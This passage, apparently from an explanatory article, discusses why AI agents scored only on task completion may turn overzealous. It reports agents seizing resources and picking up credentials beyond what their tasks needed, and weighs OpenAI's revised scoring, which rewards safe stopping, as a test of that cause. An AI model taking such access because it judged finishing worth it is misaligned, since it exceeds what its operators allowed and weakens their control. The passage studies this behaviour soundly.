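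An agent may become overzealous because of how its training was scored. If developers score thousands of tasks only by whether the agent finished them, finishing goes along with reward in every task, and training would strengthen the tendency to finish for the same reason that Ngo and colleagues expected it to strengthen the pursuit of resources. The resulting agent would take resources when it is stuck on its task and leave them alone when it isn't, which is roughly what the office experiment found. On this account, faulty scoring leads to zeal, and the general proxy that current training teaches is finishing the job by any means that the scoring accepts.

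OpenAI's response to the July incident gives researchers a way to check whether a strong desire to finish tasks led agents to seek extra access. The company is expanding its use of scoring that covers how an agent did its work as well as whether it finished, and that rewards an agent for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken. OpenAI reports that its later model GPT-6 Astra, after changes to its training data and scoring, drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Since several things changed at once, the improvement can't be credited to the scoring alone. If agents trained in the new way stop seeking extra access when a task is impossible, the desire to finish was probably the cause. If they learn to stop on impossible tasks but still pick up credentials that ordinary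 tasks don't need, developers will have to look for another desire that better scoring of broken tasks didn't change.
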